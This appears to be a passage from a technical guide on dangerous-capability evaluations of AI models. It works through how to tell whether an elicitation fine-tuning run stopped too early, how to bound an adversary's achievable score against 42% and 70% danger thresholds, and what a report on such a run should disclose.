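Suppose a run ends with a 40% success rate on 100 held-out tasks, and the safety claim covers an adversary with ten times the compute. The evaluator extends the run to twice its compute and scores ten checkpoints along the way, with 18 attempts per task. If W is 0.12, as in the earlier examples, the slope has an error of 0.8 percentage points per doubling of compute.

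After the extension, another 2.3 doublings remain before the adversary's budget. If later doublings add no more than the last one did, a rough upper limit on the score is:

upper limit = score after the extension + 2.3 × (slope + 1.645 × slope error)

If the score rises from 40% to 45%, the slope is 5 points per doubling and the limit is about 60%. If the score stays at 40%, the limit is 43%. With only one attempt per task, the slope error is 3.4 points per doubling, and the limit for a score that stays at 40% is 53%.

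The table shows how these and other results would affect the verdict on the run, and the safety claim at two different danger thresholds.

| Result | Verdict on the run | Threshold of 42% | Threshold of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extension rises to 45% | Stopped too early | Crossed, so the claim fails | Below it with this recipe (limit 60%) |
| The extension stays at 40%, and the repeats and known-answer test agree | Flat under this recipe, to within 1.3 points per doubling | Undecided (limit 43%) | Below it with this recipe |
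| The extension stays at 40%, but with one attempt per task | Undecided | Undecided (limit 53%) | Below it with this recipe |
| The extension stays at 40%, but a second seed reaches 52% | First run stalled; the recipe can do better | Crossed, so the claim fails | Undecided; extend the better run |
| The extension stays at 40%, but a branch with a higher turn limit reaches 48% | Flat under the old recipe only | Crossed, so the claim fails | Undecided; extend the branch |
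| The extension stays at 40%, but the known-answer test fails | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; repair the pipeline and start again |

Knowing whether a run stopped too early does not settle the decision about the model. A run that rises to 45% clearly stopped too early, but the evaluator may not need to continue it if the threshold is 70%. A run that has plateaued under its training recipe can still be too close to a threshold of 42% to support a safety claim.

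With the threshold at 42%, more precise measurements may not be enough. Even if the measured slope were exactly zero, its error would have to fall to about 0.5 to rule out a 2-point gain over the remaining 2.3 doublings. That would take more than twice as many attempts, and the result would apply only to these 100 tasks. As an estimate for similar tasks in general, the 40% has an error of about 3.5 points from the choice of tasks alone. The evaluator would need more than 800 tasks to get the top of a one-sided 95% interval below 42%, even without allowing for any gain from further training.

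The adversary could also spend the larger budget on ten separate runs of the original length. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs would on average score about 4.6 points above a typical one, or nearly 45%. An evaluator in this position should probably assume the adversary can reach 42% rather than spend more compute trying to prove otherwise.

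A threshold of 70% calls for different evidence. The score would have to rise by 30 points, or 9 points for each of the 3.3 doublings from the end of the original run. Even the noisy extension with one attempt per task makes that unlikely if progress continues at a similar rate. The main risks are a much better recipe and a sudden jump on tasks that the model now fails. The evaluator should therefore spend the remaining compute on branches and check whether success on the hardest tasks is slowly increasing. If no branch does much better, success on the hardest tasks is not increasing, and the known-answer test succeeds, the evaluator can reasonably report that the adversary would probably stay below 70% with methods similar to those tested.

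Together, the tests take almost five times the compute of the original run if the extension, the known-answer test and each of two repeats use as much as that run, and each of three branches uses a quarter as much. The known-answer test should come first, ideally before the main run, because a failure would make a flat result from any of the others hard to interpret.

### What to disclose

For others to check the verdict, a report on an elicitation run should include:

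- **The claim:** the danger threshold, the adversary's assumed budget, and the largest further gain that the evidence doesn't rule out.
- **The starting point:** the exact checkpoint, its success rate, and how often it refused the tasks.
- **The recipe:** the algorithm, reward, learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of training tasks, and limits on context and turns.
- **The length of training:** steps, episodes, tokens and GPU-hours, with at least one of them in the same unit as the adversary's budget.
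- **The scores:** unsmoothed results for every checkpoint, with the number of tasks and attempts, and separate results for each task where possible.
- **The training logs:** the shares of groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and the shares of episodes that crashed or reached the length limit.
- **The stopping rule:** when the evaluator chose it, how they selected the reported checkpoint, and whether they measured it again with new attempts.
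- **The other runs:** every extension, repeat and branch, including those that failed or collapsed, and the comparison run for each branch.
- **The known-answer test:** what improvement was possible, how much of it the pipeline achieved, and how closely the test resembled the real run.

Results for each task let a reader recalculate the errors and fit other curves. The list of other runs shows how many chances the evaluator had to find a lucky result. Without knowing the stopping rule, a reader can't tell whether the run ended at a planned point or when the curve happened to look flat.

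Some of this information could help an adversary. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues shared only high-level details of their procedure, and they did not release the fine-tuned weights. But publishing checkpoint scores, step counts and GPU-hours would probably carry little risk, because they reveal neither the training tasks nor the weights. If the procedure is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator can show it to an outside reviewer in confidence.
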